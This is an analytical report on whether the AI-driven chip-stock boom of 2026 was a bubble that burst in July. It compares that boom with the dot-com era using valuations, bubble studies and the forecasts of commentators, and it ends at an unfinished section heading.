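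Some of the money would also return to chip companies. SpaceX planned to spend the proceeds on rockets, satellites and computing for AI, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors who sold Nvidia shares to buy SpaceX were therefore helping to pay for AI processors.

Fear of later share sales is a more plausible link. In July, investors still had a reason to sell before the August lock-up date and two more huge flotations brought more shares onto the market. But that fear would have affected the whole market, and most shares outside the chip industry held up well.

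Rapley thought the US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, announced around the time of the flotation, might matter more than the flotation itself. The government later lifted the controls, but he argued that foreign customers had realized they could lose access to American AI and had begun trying Chinese models. This could reduce American developers' profits for years. However, neither the controls nor the flotation explains the market's peak well, because chip shares set records after both.

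### Schiff's record and his interest in gold

Schiff is best known for warning about the American housing market before the 2008 crisis. He also predicted a collapse of the dollar and runaway inflation in the years that followed, but neither happened. He founded a gold dealer, SchiffGold, and regularly recommends gold, which tends to appeal to people who distrust shares and currencies. The notes for *A Complete Meltdown Is Coming*, the 13 June episode of his podcast The Peter Schiff Show, include an advertisement for a company with a copper and gold mine.

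Those notes also contain his best call of the summer, "This is the peak of the bubble," which came nine days before the chip index peaked. But in the same notes he put inflation on course for 6.2% in 2026, and consumer prices then fell 0.4% in June. He attributed that fall to a temporary drop in oil prices, according to The Peter Schiff Show's *The AI Cash Cows Just Became Cash Vacuums*.

He has also named several causes for the crash he expects. In May he thought rising interest rates would burst the bubble and most AI stocks would go to zero, according to Schiff Sovereign's *The Debt, the AI Bubble, and Strategy’s Liquidity Crisis*. On 20 July he emphasized Chinese competition, and in a later show he said Japan's debt problems would burst a much larger American bubble, according to Podbean. Someone who expects a crash all year, for one reason or another, will be right whenever one comes,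 so his prediction is little evidence that one has begun.

Schiff's criticism of AI spending matters more for chip stocks than his comments on SpaceX. Ehsan (2026), in *The $1 Trillion AI CapEx Bubble Is Hiding a Massive Capital Misallocation*, reports that Schiff considered much of the money spent on AI hardware wasted, partly because the processors would be obsolete within five years. So when he says AI is not a bubble, he means the technology is useful, but he still thinks companies have built too much of it. If he is right that they have overbuilt, chipmakers' profits would fall along with their share prices.

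## How close is the comparison with the dot-com bubble?

The internet changed the economy, but many early investors in internet companies lost most of their money. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 78% in the two and a half years after March 2000, according to The Next Web. As in 2000, chip shares had risen fast by mid-2026, a few companies made up a large share of the market, and those companies were building ahead of demand. But AI stocks were much cheaper relative to profits than technology stocks were in 2000, which is reassuring only if the profits last.

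Around the time of the July sell-off, people compared different aspects of the AI boom and the dot-com bubble. Fund manager George Noble expected the damage to be "more significant" this time, according to HoweStreet's *AI Bust Fallout ‘More Significant’ Than Dot-Com* (2026). *AI-Euphorie wie zur Dotcom-Zeit* (2026), a German summary of an investor's article, cited valuations, market psychology and where companies were investing.

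In Econbrowser's *Imagine*, the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that if business investment again peaked three quarters after share prices, it would start to fall after the first quarter of 2027. Professional forecasters expected it to keep growing. But Chinn thought the analogy with 2000 was flawed, because most of the Magnificent Seven had been able to pay for their investment out of profits and were only now starting to borrow.

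Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026), from an investment firm, compared price charts and found that chip shares had followed the Nasdaq's path from 1996 to 2000: a steady climb, a brief correction and then a nearly vertical rise. This is weak evidence, since anyone can choose dates and scales that make two steep rises overlap.

Strategists had also been arguing since the spring about which year of the dot-com boom 2026 resembled. *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Julian Emanuel of Evercore ISI thought 2026 felt like 1999, because even doctors and Uber drivers were talking about AI stocks. The fund manager Dan Niles thought it was closer to 1997, with years of building still to come.

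### Greenspan's question

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the dot-com years their best-known phrase on 5 December 1996. In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, Greenspan (1996) asked how we know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". He was discussing which prices a central bank should watch, and did not answer the question or forecast a fall. He added that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens production, jobs or price stability, and noted that the 1987 crash had done the economy little harm.

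American shares had risen more than 60% in two years by then, according to BloombergQuint's *Greenspan’s Irrational Exuberance Looks Entrenched, 20 Years On*. The S&P 500 lost 0.64% the next day. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, calculated that the wider American market then returned another 114%, including dividends, before it peaked in March 2000. The Nasdaq rose much further.

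| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Compared with the day of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | about 1,300 | – |
| 10 March 2000 (peak) | 5,048.62 | +288% |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 1,114.11 | −14% |
| 23 April 2015 (first close above the 2000 peak) | 5,056.06 | +289% |

The Nasdaq took even longer to recover after adjusting for inflation. According to R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*, the inflation-adjusted index was 21% lower in February 2009 than on the day of Greenspan's speech. It had only just about regained its 2000 peak when the article was published, which was around 2017 judging by the growth rates it gives.

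The Nasdaq was lower almost six years after the speech than on the day it was given, so anyone who took the speech as a warning about Nasdaq prices was eventually right. But someone who bet $100 against the index that day would have been down $288 at the peak. Selling the market as a whole was a mistake even in the long run. An investor who bought on the day of the speech and held for 18 years earned 8.1% a year, by Elfenbein's figures, while one who bought at the March 2000 peak earned only about 4.5% a year up to the same date.

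Greenspan died at 100 on Monday 22 June 2026, the day the chip index set its record. Earlier that month, Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan, had said there was "a lot of exuberance out there" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Irrational exuberance*). An investor could not use Dimon's remark or Greenspan's question to decide when to sell.

### The falls that did not end the boom

The Nasdaq fell 13% to 26% four times in the years before its dot-com peak and recovered each time (Xu Liang, 2026, *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了*). In 1996 investors feared a glut of memory chips, in 1997 they doubted the quality of companies' profits, and in 1998 they cut risk in every market.

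Xu argues that the fall in share prices in 2000 was different because it caused further falls. Lower share prices cut off funding for young companies, which then stopped buying equipment. This reduced their suppliers' profits, and share prices fell again.

On 28 July 2026 the Nasdaq-100, an index of about 100 large companies, closed 9.5% below its June high. Each of the four falls that the Nasdaq Composite recovered from was larger. The chip index fell about 30%, but it covers only one industry, so it is a poor comparison for either Nasdaq index.

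Xu thought July looked like a mixture of the first three falls. He listed five signs of a real burst: large customers repeatedly cut their AI budgets; prices and capacity use fall at the same time; orders, inventories and customers' payments get worse; customers who depend on outside funding stop expanding; and lower share prices start to reduce real demand. He would conclude that the bubble had burst only if these signs appeared together. They are better tests than the size of a fall, but they appear late. In 2000, the Nasdaq lost 37% by 23 May and then gained 35% by 17 July before falling again. SOXX's 16.8% rebound in four sessions at the end of July 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what would follow.

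### Valuations, spending and debt

Shares in 2026 look much less expensive by one of the two most common measures than by the other. In June the S&P 500 traded at about 21 times expected profit, compared with 25 at the 2000 peak, according to ETF Trends. Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years, was about 42, close to its record of 44.

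Both can be right because profits had grown so much. If a share costs $210, and the company has averaged $5 of profit over ten years but should make $10 next year, Shiller's ratio is 42 and the forward ratio is 21. In 2026, expected profit was likewise about twice its ten-year average, compared with about 1.8 times in 2000. A buyer in 2026 paid less for each dollar of expected profit than a buyer in 2000, but relied at least as heavily on profits staying unusually high.

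Technology shares were much cheaper than in 2000. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial, quoted by Lichtenberg, put them at about 25 times expected profit, against 58 at the dot-com peak. He also compared the Nasdaq-100's gain of about 140% since the release of ChatGPT with its 1,090% gain between the flotation of the browser company Netscape and March 2000. Those gains work out at about 29% and 71% a year. The chip index was an exception, nearly doubling in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

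Losses were also less common. In the autumn of 2025, 4% of the technology and telecom companies in the S&P 500 were losing money, compared with 12% just before the 2000 peak, according to Oxford Economics figures reported by Fortune (2025). Interactive Brokers noted that more than 20 companies, a fifth of one index, made no profit in the late 1990s, and described the difference between the two periods as "maturity."

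| | Dot-com boom | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, price to expected profit | 25 (2000 peak) | about 21 (June) | ETF Trends |
| Technology shares, price to expected profit | 58 (2000 peak) | about 25 (May) | Lichtenberg |
| Shiller's ratio | about 44 (December 1999) | about 42 (June) | ETF Trends |
| Ten largest companies' share of S&P 500 value | 25% (2000) | about 36% (June) | ETF Trends |
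| Ten largest companies' share of S&P 500 profits | about 17% (1996) | 34% (May) | Lichtenberg |
| Loss-making technology and telecom companies in the S&P 500 | 12% (before the peak) | 4% (autumn 2025) | Fortune |
| Capex compared with American output | roughly 1% (telecom companies, 2000) | a little over 2% (four hyperscalers) | Estimates explained below |

Sources differ slightly on some of these figures. The Next Web dates the peak of Shiller's ratio to March 2000 and puts the ten largest companies at 27% of the index then. Lichtenberg puts the ten largest at 41% in May 2026. With 41% of the value and 34% of the profits, they cost about 35% more per dollar of profit than the rest of the index, but their profits accounted for most of their weight.

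The comparison of capital spending is rough. The 2026 figure is the hyperscalers' planned spending of about $725 billion as a share of US GDP, although they spend some of it abroad. Estimates of telecom companies' investment at its peak are usually around 1% of GDP. The AI building boom therefore looks larger, even allowing for large errors.

AI companies relied less on debt than telecom companies had, but the difference was shrinking. By May 2026, AI companies accounted for roughly half of all new investment-grade bonds, according to Lichtenberg. Selling bonds is much safer for Microsoft than it was for a telecom start-up with few customers, because Microsoft could repay them with income from its other businesses.

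Far fewer weak companies went public in 2026 than during the dot-com bubble. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps the standard statistics on flotations, found that about four in five companies that went public in the United States in 1999 and 2000 were losing money. In the second quarter of 2026, one loss-making company, SpaceX, raised about 70% of all the money from American flotations. Weak companies may have stayed off the stock market because they could raise money privately, with AI start-ups taking nearly 87% of venture capital. ETF Trends argues that the speculative excess has moved to private markets, where it is harder to see and bet against. If so, measures based on listed companies would miss it.

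### Cisco and Nvidia

Cisco made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. Anyone building part of the network needed them, much as AI developers need Nvidia's processors. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, according to INDmoney's *Is AI Bubble the Next Dot-Com Bubble?*.

Cisco then traded at more than 120 times its earnings, while Nvidia traded at about 27 times expected profit in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *Phil Rosen*. Another estimate, for the end of June, put Nvidia at only 18. To see what these ratios ask of a company, suppose a buyer wants to earn 10% a year for ten years, receives no dividends and can sell at 20 times profit. Then

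required growth in profit = starting ratio × 1.1¹⁰ ÷ 20

| Starting ratio | Profit must multiply by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (Cisco, 2000) | 15.6 | 32% |
| 27 (Nvidia, higher estimate) | 3.5 | 13% |
| 18 (Nvidia, lower estimate) | 2.3 | 9% |

Cisco's yearly profit grew 2.9 times, from $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year to $7.8 billion in 2010. But in the summer of 2010 its shares were still about 70% below their peak, and they did not close above it until December 2025. The same growth would have been enough for an investor who had paid 18 times yearly profit for the shares, but not quite enough for one who had paid 27 times.

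But Nvidia's ratio depends on a forecast. If its profits were half the forecast, a buyer who paid 18 times expected profits would have paid 36 times actual profits. Cisco's experience shows how such forecasts can go wrong. Its products were also in short supply in 2000, and when parts are scarce, customers order early or order the same thing from several suppliers, so orders overstate demand. Cisco stocked up to meet those orders, and when they vanished in 2001, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Xu puts suppliers that benefit from shortages and early orders among the AI companies whose valuations might never recover. That description fits memory makers at least as well as Nvidia.

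One important difference is that many of Cisco's customers were young companies that needed new funding every year or two, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are among the most profitable companies in the world. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio weakens this distinction, since it resembles the loans telecom equipment makers gave their customers.

Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, may resemble Cisco more than Nvidia does. It traded at 29 times its yearly sales in June, "identical to peak Cisco," according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The Bubble Moved*.

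Nvidia's lower valuation did not prevent a similar fall. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) reports that its shares were 48% below their high by late November. Cisco ended 2000 down 52%.

### The fibre that came too early

After a 1996 law opened the American telephone market to more competition, companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many investors believed a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year.

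Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold. Nobody built enough capacity for all of that claimed growth, but building for even a small part of it produced far too much. Engineers were also learning to send more data down each fibre, which added capacity without new cable.

Prices for carrying data collapsed, and much of the fibre lay unused. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean firm later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and video services eventually needed the capacity. They got it cheaply because the original investors had already taken the loss.

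Unlike the dot-com fibre, AI data centres were not standing empty in mid-2026. Memory was scarce, and Moonshot ran short of processors soon after it released Kimi K3. A glut could still follow once the new factories and data centres opened. Demand that arrived late would then help investors less than it helped the owners of fibre, because an AI processor may be obsolete in five years, whereas cable laid in 1999 was still useful after ten. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value than the processors.

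### How often do steep rises end in a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline," and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on American industries between 1928 and 2012. It examined industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counted a crash if the shares then fell at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

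They found 40 such rises, and 21 ended in a crash. For an industry picked at random, the chance of a crash was 14%. It increased with the size of the rise:

| Minimum two-year return, both in total and above the market | Number of rises | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, but the other 19 gained 46%, so an investor who held all 40 roughly broke even. Selling early could also be costly. Computer software shares rose another 59% in the 11 months after the method identified the industry as a candidate in March 1999, and computer hardware rose 113% in 17 months.

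Chip shares seem to belong in this group, but they might not have qualified by the study's method. The chip index rose about 160% in the two years to the end of June 2026, from roughly 5,500 to 14,240, while the S&P 500 rose 37%. The gap of more than 120 percentage points is close to the row where 76% crashed. However, the study weights companies by their full market value, which would give Nvidia far more influence than it has in the chip index, and Nvidia's shares rose only about 60% over those two years.

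July's fall would not have counted as a crash, because the index was down only about 30% at its lowest close. The two-year window runs until mid-2028.

The industries that crashed also differed from the others before they fell. Their shares had become more volatile, more of their companies had issued new shares, and the shares of younger companies had risen more than those of older ones. Shiller's ratio for the whole market averaged 25 before crashes and 19 otherwise. Sales growth was high in both groups, so fast-growing sales don't prove that AI stocks are safe.

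Acceleration, meaning how much of the two-year rise came in the second year, is the most worrying of these signs for chip shares. Greenwood and colleagues measure it by subtracting the first year's return from the two-year return. The average was 123 percentage points for industries that crashed and 91 for those that did not. For the chip index, the figure was nearly 160, because the index had barely moved in the year to June 2025.

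Other signs were milder. Micron and Intel are old companies, and SK Hynix's record sale increased its share count by only 2.5%, half the study's threshold for a share issue. The study's sample is also small, and its 40 rises are not fully independent, because several of the crashes date from 1929 or 2000. But the study's results abroad were much the same, with 53 of 107 rises ending in a crash.

### What the statistical tests found

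Another kind of test looks for explosive growth, in which a price grows faster the higher it gets. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives the basic equation, which in simplified form is

change in price = *α* + *β* × previous price + random noise

If *β* is zero, the price wanders with no such tendency. If it is clearly above zero, each rise tends to be followed by a larger one, as might happen when people buy because prices are going up. But profits can also grow explosively while a new technology spreads, so a *β* above zero does not prove that there is a bubble.

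*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in simulated markets that contained a new technology but no bubble. The standard test reported a bubble in 93% to 100% of cases, when it should have done so in 5%. The paper then used productivity, technology investment and patents to estimate how much of real share prices the technology could explain, and tested the remainder. This adjusted test found explosive growth in the dot-com years only from December 1999 to March 2000, and none in the index during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

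This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a bubble can itself raise investment and patents. The adjustment would then remove part of the bubble along with the technology's effect. The paper therefore says that its result limits how large a bubble could be but does not rule one out. Its data also end before the chip index doubled.

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) looked for bubbles in 12 large technology companies between 2022 and 2026, using a test that allows for prices swinging more at some times than at others. It found bubbles in six of them, whereas an older test found bubbles in 11. They dated continuing bubbles in TSMC from September 2025 and in Alphabet and Micron from October 2025. The evidence was strongest for Micron, and they found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole.

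Micron's profits had grown even faster than its share price by mid-2026, so explosive profits could explain that result. The test also identifies a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, yet Nvidia's shares were far higher in June 2026 than when that supposed bubble ended. It dates the start of the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq to April 1995, when the index was below 900. Anyone who sold then would have got a lower price than at the bottom of the crash in 2002. The test may be good at spotting unusual growth, but investors could not have used it to decide when to sell.

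### Which parts of the comparison hold

By November, the falls in individual shares looked much like those of 2000. Mackintosh listed seven technology companies that existed during both sell-offs. Their median fall from their highs was 54% by the end of 2000 and 53% by late November 2026. The S&P 500 had fallen 12%, compared with almost 15% in 2000. But the list leaves out companies that did not survive the dot-com crash, and share prices can halve without a bubble.

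In October 2025 Fortune quoted the argument that a serious break in the bond market was less likely than in 2000 because the Federal Reserve looked set to cut interest rates, whereas it had raised them in 1999 and 2000. That difference disappeared when, according to IntuitionLabs, the Fed raised rates on 16 September 2026 for the first time in more than three years.

The comparison is strongest on the dominance of a few companies, the risk of overbuilding and the speed of the rise in chip shares, and weakest on valuations and current profits, where Nvidia in 2026 was very different from Cisco in 2000. Mackintosh also points out that the dot-com crash led to a recession, while there had been none in 2026 when he wrote.

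A collapse is also less likely to happen the way it did in 2000. Cisco's customers stopped buying largely because investors stopped funding them. Microsoft and Amazon can keep buying chips after share prices fall if they still believe in the investment. OpenAI and other companies that depend on outside money have much less choice, so the risk of a repeat grows as they account for more of the orders.

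## Who said in July that the bubble had burst, and who disagreed?

Most of the people who said in July that an AI bubble had burst were independent commentators, and few worked at the big investment banks. Some of the commentators meant only that chip shares had been too expensive. Several bank strategists also thought chip shares were too expensive, but didn't use the word "bubble". People disagreed most about how long chipmakers' record profits would last.

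### "It's done"

Peter Schiff said on 20 July that the bubble had probably popped, but on 28 July he said it still had plenty of air left. The same day, Nick Beams of the World Socialist Web Site saw "clear indications" that it was "starting to rapidly deflate". He cited the unproven returns on data centres, cheap Chinese models and Nvidia's proposed guarantee for OpenAI. A crash would suit the site's politics, but many investors shared these worries.

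The Australian commentator David Llewellyn-Smith was blunter on 30 July, in MacroBusiness' *Put a cork in the AI bubble. It's done* (2026). He wrote that the bubble "was always in the chips, not in the hyperscalers buying them," and cited lower valuations, less borrowing and a collapse in momentum as evidence. The article appeared within hours of what was probably the chip index's lowest close of the month. Llewellyn-Smith publishes the site, which sells subscriptions, and is chief strategist at two investment funds, so he has a commercial interest in striking headlines.

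### Warnings of a burst still to come

Capital Economics, a London research firm, said on 25 June that the "equity bubble" was "close to bursting", according to Fortune (2026). The chip index had peaked three days earlier. The firm thought investors' hopes for future profits were becoming unrealistic, but it expected one last surge. It forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 12% to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall 21% to about 6,500, which is 12% below its level on 26 June.

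Writing on HoweStreet on 23 July, the portfolio manager Danielle Park introduced George Noble's comparison with the dot-com crash. She too expected most of the losses to come later, writing that "a historic take-back period is baked into current pricing".

Central bankers warned of the risk of a fall but did not say whether there was a bubble. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 7 July that "the risk of a sharp correction in equity markets remains high". Bailey (2026), in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, said that crowded positions, hedge funds' borrowing and leveraged ETFs could make a fall worse. Within a month, all three had done so in Seoul or New York.

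He also said that American shares looked expensive even without the 30 most important AI companies. After adjusting for bond yields, the rest of the S&P 500 was about as expensive relative to past profits as at any time since 2007.

A week later, the day after SK Hynix fell 15%, British MPs asked Bailey whether the risks to financial stability had grown since January. He said yes, but he singled out the conflict in the Gulf and the danger of cyberattacks using new AI models, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He mentioned borrowing in equity markets only later, while discussing bank rules.

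On 8 July the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) described the risks to the world economy as more balanced than in April, but still listed a fall in financial markets among them. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) gave "a reassessment of AI profitability" as a possible trigger for such a fall. The IMF had just raised its forecast for South Korea's 2026 growth by 0.7 percentage points, to 2.6%, largely because of AI exports, and warned that a downturn in AI would hurt Korea.

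The IMF and the Bank of England have reasons to sound cautious, even though they don't sell shares. If officials miss a crisis, people remember it much longer than they remember a false alarm. A statement that a risk is high is also very hard to disprove.

### Too much for chips, but not for AI

On 9 July, Daum's *Chip stocks stumble* (2026) reported that Michael Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, had advised clients to own fewer shares in memory makers. He thought the hyperscalers might soon spend more carefully, and noted that Meta planned to sell spare computing capacity to other companies. A company with spare capacity may order fewer chips next year. His colleague Lisa Shalett thought the hyperscalers' shares looked "downright cheap".

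The advice on memory worked well for the rest of the month. Even after the record rebound on 31 July, SK Hynix's Seoul shares were about a fifth below their 9 July price.

Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer at Valueworks, expected chip shares to bounce but not to lead the next stage of the bull market. "They've had their day in the sun," he said in Vlastelica's article of 2 August. He thought chipmakers' profit margins would have to come down because they were so far above their historical levels.

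Dhaval Joshi, until recently a strategist at BCA Research in London, called the chip boom a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says*, reported in mid-August that Joshi saw a "rolling sequence of bubbles". In Joshi's view, investors had bid up software companies, then silver (a good conductor for data centres), then chipmakers, each time because they misjudged who would profit from AI. He thought the chip boom was unwinding and that the unwinding "has further to go", because chipmakers have little to protect their margins once supply catches up with demand. He expected capital spending on AI to peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027.

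July's share prices partly support this narrower verdict. Micron fell 29% in the month and Intel fell 35%, its worst month since September 2000, while Nvidia and Broadcom rose. So even "chips" is too broad a description of what investors were abandoning. But every company in the chip index, including Nvidia and Broadcom, ended July below its 22 June price.

### A correction in a sound boom

JPMorgan's Mislav Matejka called the fall a buying opportunity. Daum quotes him as saying the chip boom was "not peaking anytime soon" and that little new supply would arrive before 2028. John Roque of 22V Research, who studies price charts, told Axios (2026) on 20 July that chip shares had risen to extremes and were now correcting, "as rash now on the downside as it was rash on the upside." Stephen Evans of Pave Finance thought the cycle still had some way to go, for investors who could tolerate the volatility.

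European and Chinese commentators also took this view. *Reality check for artificial intelligence*, from the Swiss asset manager Vontobel, concluded "no bubble" but said that financing and the supply of new data centres needed watching. Vontobel expected American hyperscalers to spend about $745 billion in 2026, over 80% more than in 2025. In China, Xu Liang thought the July sell-off looked more like the falls the Nasdaq recovered from in the 1990s than like the crash of 2000.

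On 9 July, while the Korean market was falling, the analyst Byun Jun-ho of IBK Investment & Securities said that chip shares and foreign buying in Seoul could revive if the big American technology companies showed at the end of the month that they wanted to invest more in AI. Microsoft and Amazon did so, and foreign investors bought heavily in Seoul on 31 July.

Han Ji-young of the broker Kiwoom Securities said on 9 July that the KOSPI had probably reached the bottom, because it traded at 6.25 times expected profit, just below its low of 6.27 in the 2008 crisis. The index was then more than 20% below its record, but three weeks later it was 39% below. Her comparison with 2008 was also weak, because a low ratio can mean that investors don't believe the profit forecasts. By 29 July she was saying that the crash was not a normal market move, although she saw few signs of a financial crisis or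 a bursting bubble. But a crash in the year's most popular shares is itself one sign of a bursting bubble.

Nomura kept its KOSPI target of 10,000 to 11,000 on 29 July, when the index closed at 5,663, according to Lee. The KOSPI would have to rise by 77% to 94% to reach that range. Cindy Park, who runs Nomura's research on Korean shares, expected share buybacks to drive the recovery once the forced selling eased. Buybacks alone probably couldn't produce such a large rise. The target looks less extreme if analysts' profit forecasts were right. If the KOSPI was about 20% below its record when Han measured its ratio of price to forecast profit, 10,000 points would have been only about 8.6 times that profit.

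Morningstar (2026) called the fall a "valuation reset". In early August its analysts thought Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix were undervalued, and Micron, AMD and Samsung were about fairly valued.

Many people on this side of the argument earn money when others keep investing. Banks and brokers collect fees and commissions, and Vontobel manages funds. This financial interest is plainest among those who sell advice. In *The AI Selloff Is Not the End. It Is the Setup*, Lango and Kilhefner (2026) compare the fall on 12 July with a panic in the car industry in 1908. Their publisher, InvestorPlace, sells stock tips. In *While Everyone Else Panics, These Analysts Are Buying Chips*, Wagman (2026) asks readers to call him about their portfolios.

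The forecasts below are more useful than the labels, because prices and company accounts can prove them wrong.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | 25 June | S&P 500 at 8,250 at the end of 2026, then a 21% fall |
| Wilson, Morgan Stanley | by 9 July | Hyperscalers may soon spend more carefully |
| Matejka, JPMorgan | by 9 July | No early peak in the chip boom; little new supply before 2028 |
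| Han, Kiwoom | 9 July | KOSPI probably near its bottom |
| Park, Nomura | 29 July | KOSPI at 10,000 to 11,000 |
| Lemonides, Valueworks | 2 August | Chip shares may bounce but won't lead the next rise |
| Joshi | mid-August | Chip shares fall further; AI capex peaks between late 2026 and mid-2027 |

### How much of this was about words?

Some of the strongest verdicts appeared in the headlines of more cautious articles. MacroBusiness' *AI bubble pops* (2026), published on 17 July, describes a "technical correction" and says that several indicators suggested the cycle could continue. 金融界 published Vlastelica's article in Chinese under a stronger headline, *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026), which says that the one-way bull market in chips "collapses" and AI spending faces a "crisis of confidence". The text still includes Evans's opinion that the cycle has further to run.

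People also meant different things by a bubble. Fortune (2026) reported that in April David Royal, chief investment officer at the American financial firm Thrivent, agreed with an interviewer that the AI bubble might have burst without anyone noticing. Nvidia's price had barely moved for three quarters while its profits grew, so its forward price-to-earnings ratio had dropped from the low 30s to about 20. In Royal's sense, a bubble can burst without the share price falling much. The chip index then had its best quarter on record.

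Joshi says there is a bubble when investors can make a fortune in weeks or months and lose it just as fast. Sandisk's rise in the first half of the year and collapse in July easily meet that test. But the test leaves out profits, and it can identify a bubble only after the losses.

Morningstar's phrase is gentler, but it may describe what Llewellyn-Smith would call a bubble. If Micron's shares were fairly priced in early August, after falling 29% in July, they must have been much too expensive in June, unless Morningstar had also cut its estimate of the company's value.

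### What would count as a burst?

By convention, a fall of 20% is a bear market, but there is no agreed definition of a burst bubble. If a bubble is a price that expected profits can't justify, it has burst only when the price falls and stays down, because a quick recovery would mean that either the price wasn't too high before the fall or it is too high again.

If an AI bubble burst, and not just a bubble in chip shares, the losses should also reach other industries. Cuts to capital spending, closed funding markets and falling profits would show that the spending boom had ended too. But a share bubble can burst without them. For example, chip profits could keep growing for years while the shares never regained their June prices, which would mean investors had paid too much.

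The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) shows what a severe burst might look like. Its staff modelled a 45% fall in American shares over six quarters, with companies paying an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest on their debt compared with governments. British output ended up 2.2 percentage points lower, with higher borrowing costs accounting for about half of the loss and lower share prices for about 36%. The Bank judged that a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten Britain's financial system directly.

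| Sign of a burst | What people could see in July | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A deep fall that lasts | Chip index down about 30% and KOSPI 39% at their lowest closes; nobody could know whether it would last | Beams and Llewellyn-Smith, as a sign of a burst |
| Losses beyond one sector | S&P 500 down 0.9% between 30 June and 28 July, but most Korean shares fell | Han, who saw no wider crisis |
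| Cuts to capex | None at Amazon, Microsoft, TSMC or SK Hynix, which confirmed or raised their plans | Byun, Matejka and Vontobel, against a burst; Wilson and Joshi expected restraint or a peak |
| Closed funding markets | SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion; the five largest hyperscalers had sold $194 billion of debt by 9 July | Vontobel and the Bank of England, as something to watch |
| Falling profits | Records at SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC | Morningstar, against a burst; Lemonides and Joshi expected lower margins |

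The depth of the fall was the only evidence that clearly favoured the people who said the bubble had burst. However, capital spending and profits react slowly. Share prices fell well before orders and profits did in both the dot-com crash and the last memory-chip slump, so record profits in July 2026 were weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Funding was a better test because lenders and investors can change their minds in days. SK Hynix and CXMT both found plenty of buyers for huge share sales in July. In the last week of July, individual investors put a record $12 billion into chip ETFs, according to Vlastelica. Chip funds received a quarter of all new money put into ETFs that week, although they held only 1% of ETF assets. This demand counts against a general burst in July, but a fund that triples the daily moves of chip shares was among the favourites, which suggests that many people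 were still speculating.

### How good were the arguments?

Optimists often pointed out that chip shares were still far above their January prices. At the start of August, the chip index was up about 60% for the year. That gain shows only that people who bought in January had made money. It would justify June's prices only if January's prices had been right and the outlook for profits had since doubled along with the index.

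The size of the fall is not much better evidence of a bubble. The chip index rose or fell by at least 4% on nearly half of July's trading days. If the index typically moves 4% a day and each day's move is independent of the last, its typical move over the 26 sessions from the peak to the July low is 4% × √26, or about 20%. A 30% fall is large for shares this volatile, but not extraordinary. The more interesting question is why the shares had become so volatile. Over the 60 days to the end of July, the index swung more than at any time since the start of the Covid pandemic.

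Lemonides and Joshi had a stronger argument, because a memory maker's profit can fall much faster than its profit margin. In the second quarter SK Hynix kept about 76% of its revenue as operating profit, so chips it sold for $100 cost it about $24. If more supply pushed its margin down to 40%, which would still be excellent for most manufacturers, the same chips would sell for about $40 and earn $16. Profit would fall by 79%. At the same share price, a share that had cost 6 times profit would cost 29 times profit.

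Joshi said he would change his mind if margins returned to normal without hurting profits. To do that in this example, SK Hynix would have to sell nearly five times as many chips without spending more on each one.

The optimists' best reply is that investors had already allowed for a steep fall in profits, and that profits earned before the fall might cover much of the share price. Mirae Asset's forecasts of SK Hynix's operating profits for 2026 and 2027 add up, before tax, to nearly three-quarters of the company's market value at the close on 29 July. If the forecasts are roughly right, SK Hynix doesn't need high margins for long to justify that price. The record price in June was about twice as high, so high margins would have to last much longer to justify it.

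The reply depends on the memory shortage lasting through 2027. Matejka's forecast of little new supply before 2028 supports that assumption, but Joshi expected AI capital spending to peak by the middle of 2027. If both are right, memory makers would still suffer, because weaker demand can end a shortage even without new factories.

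## What did prices, profits and spending do from August to December?

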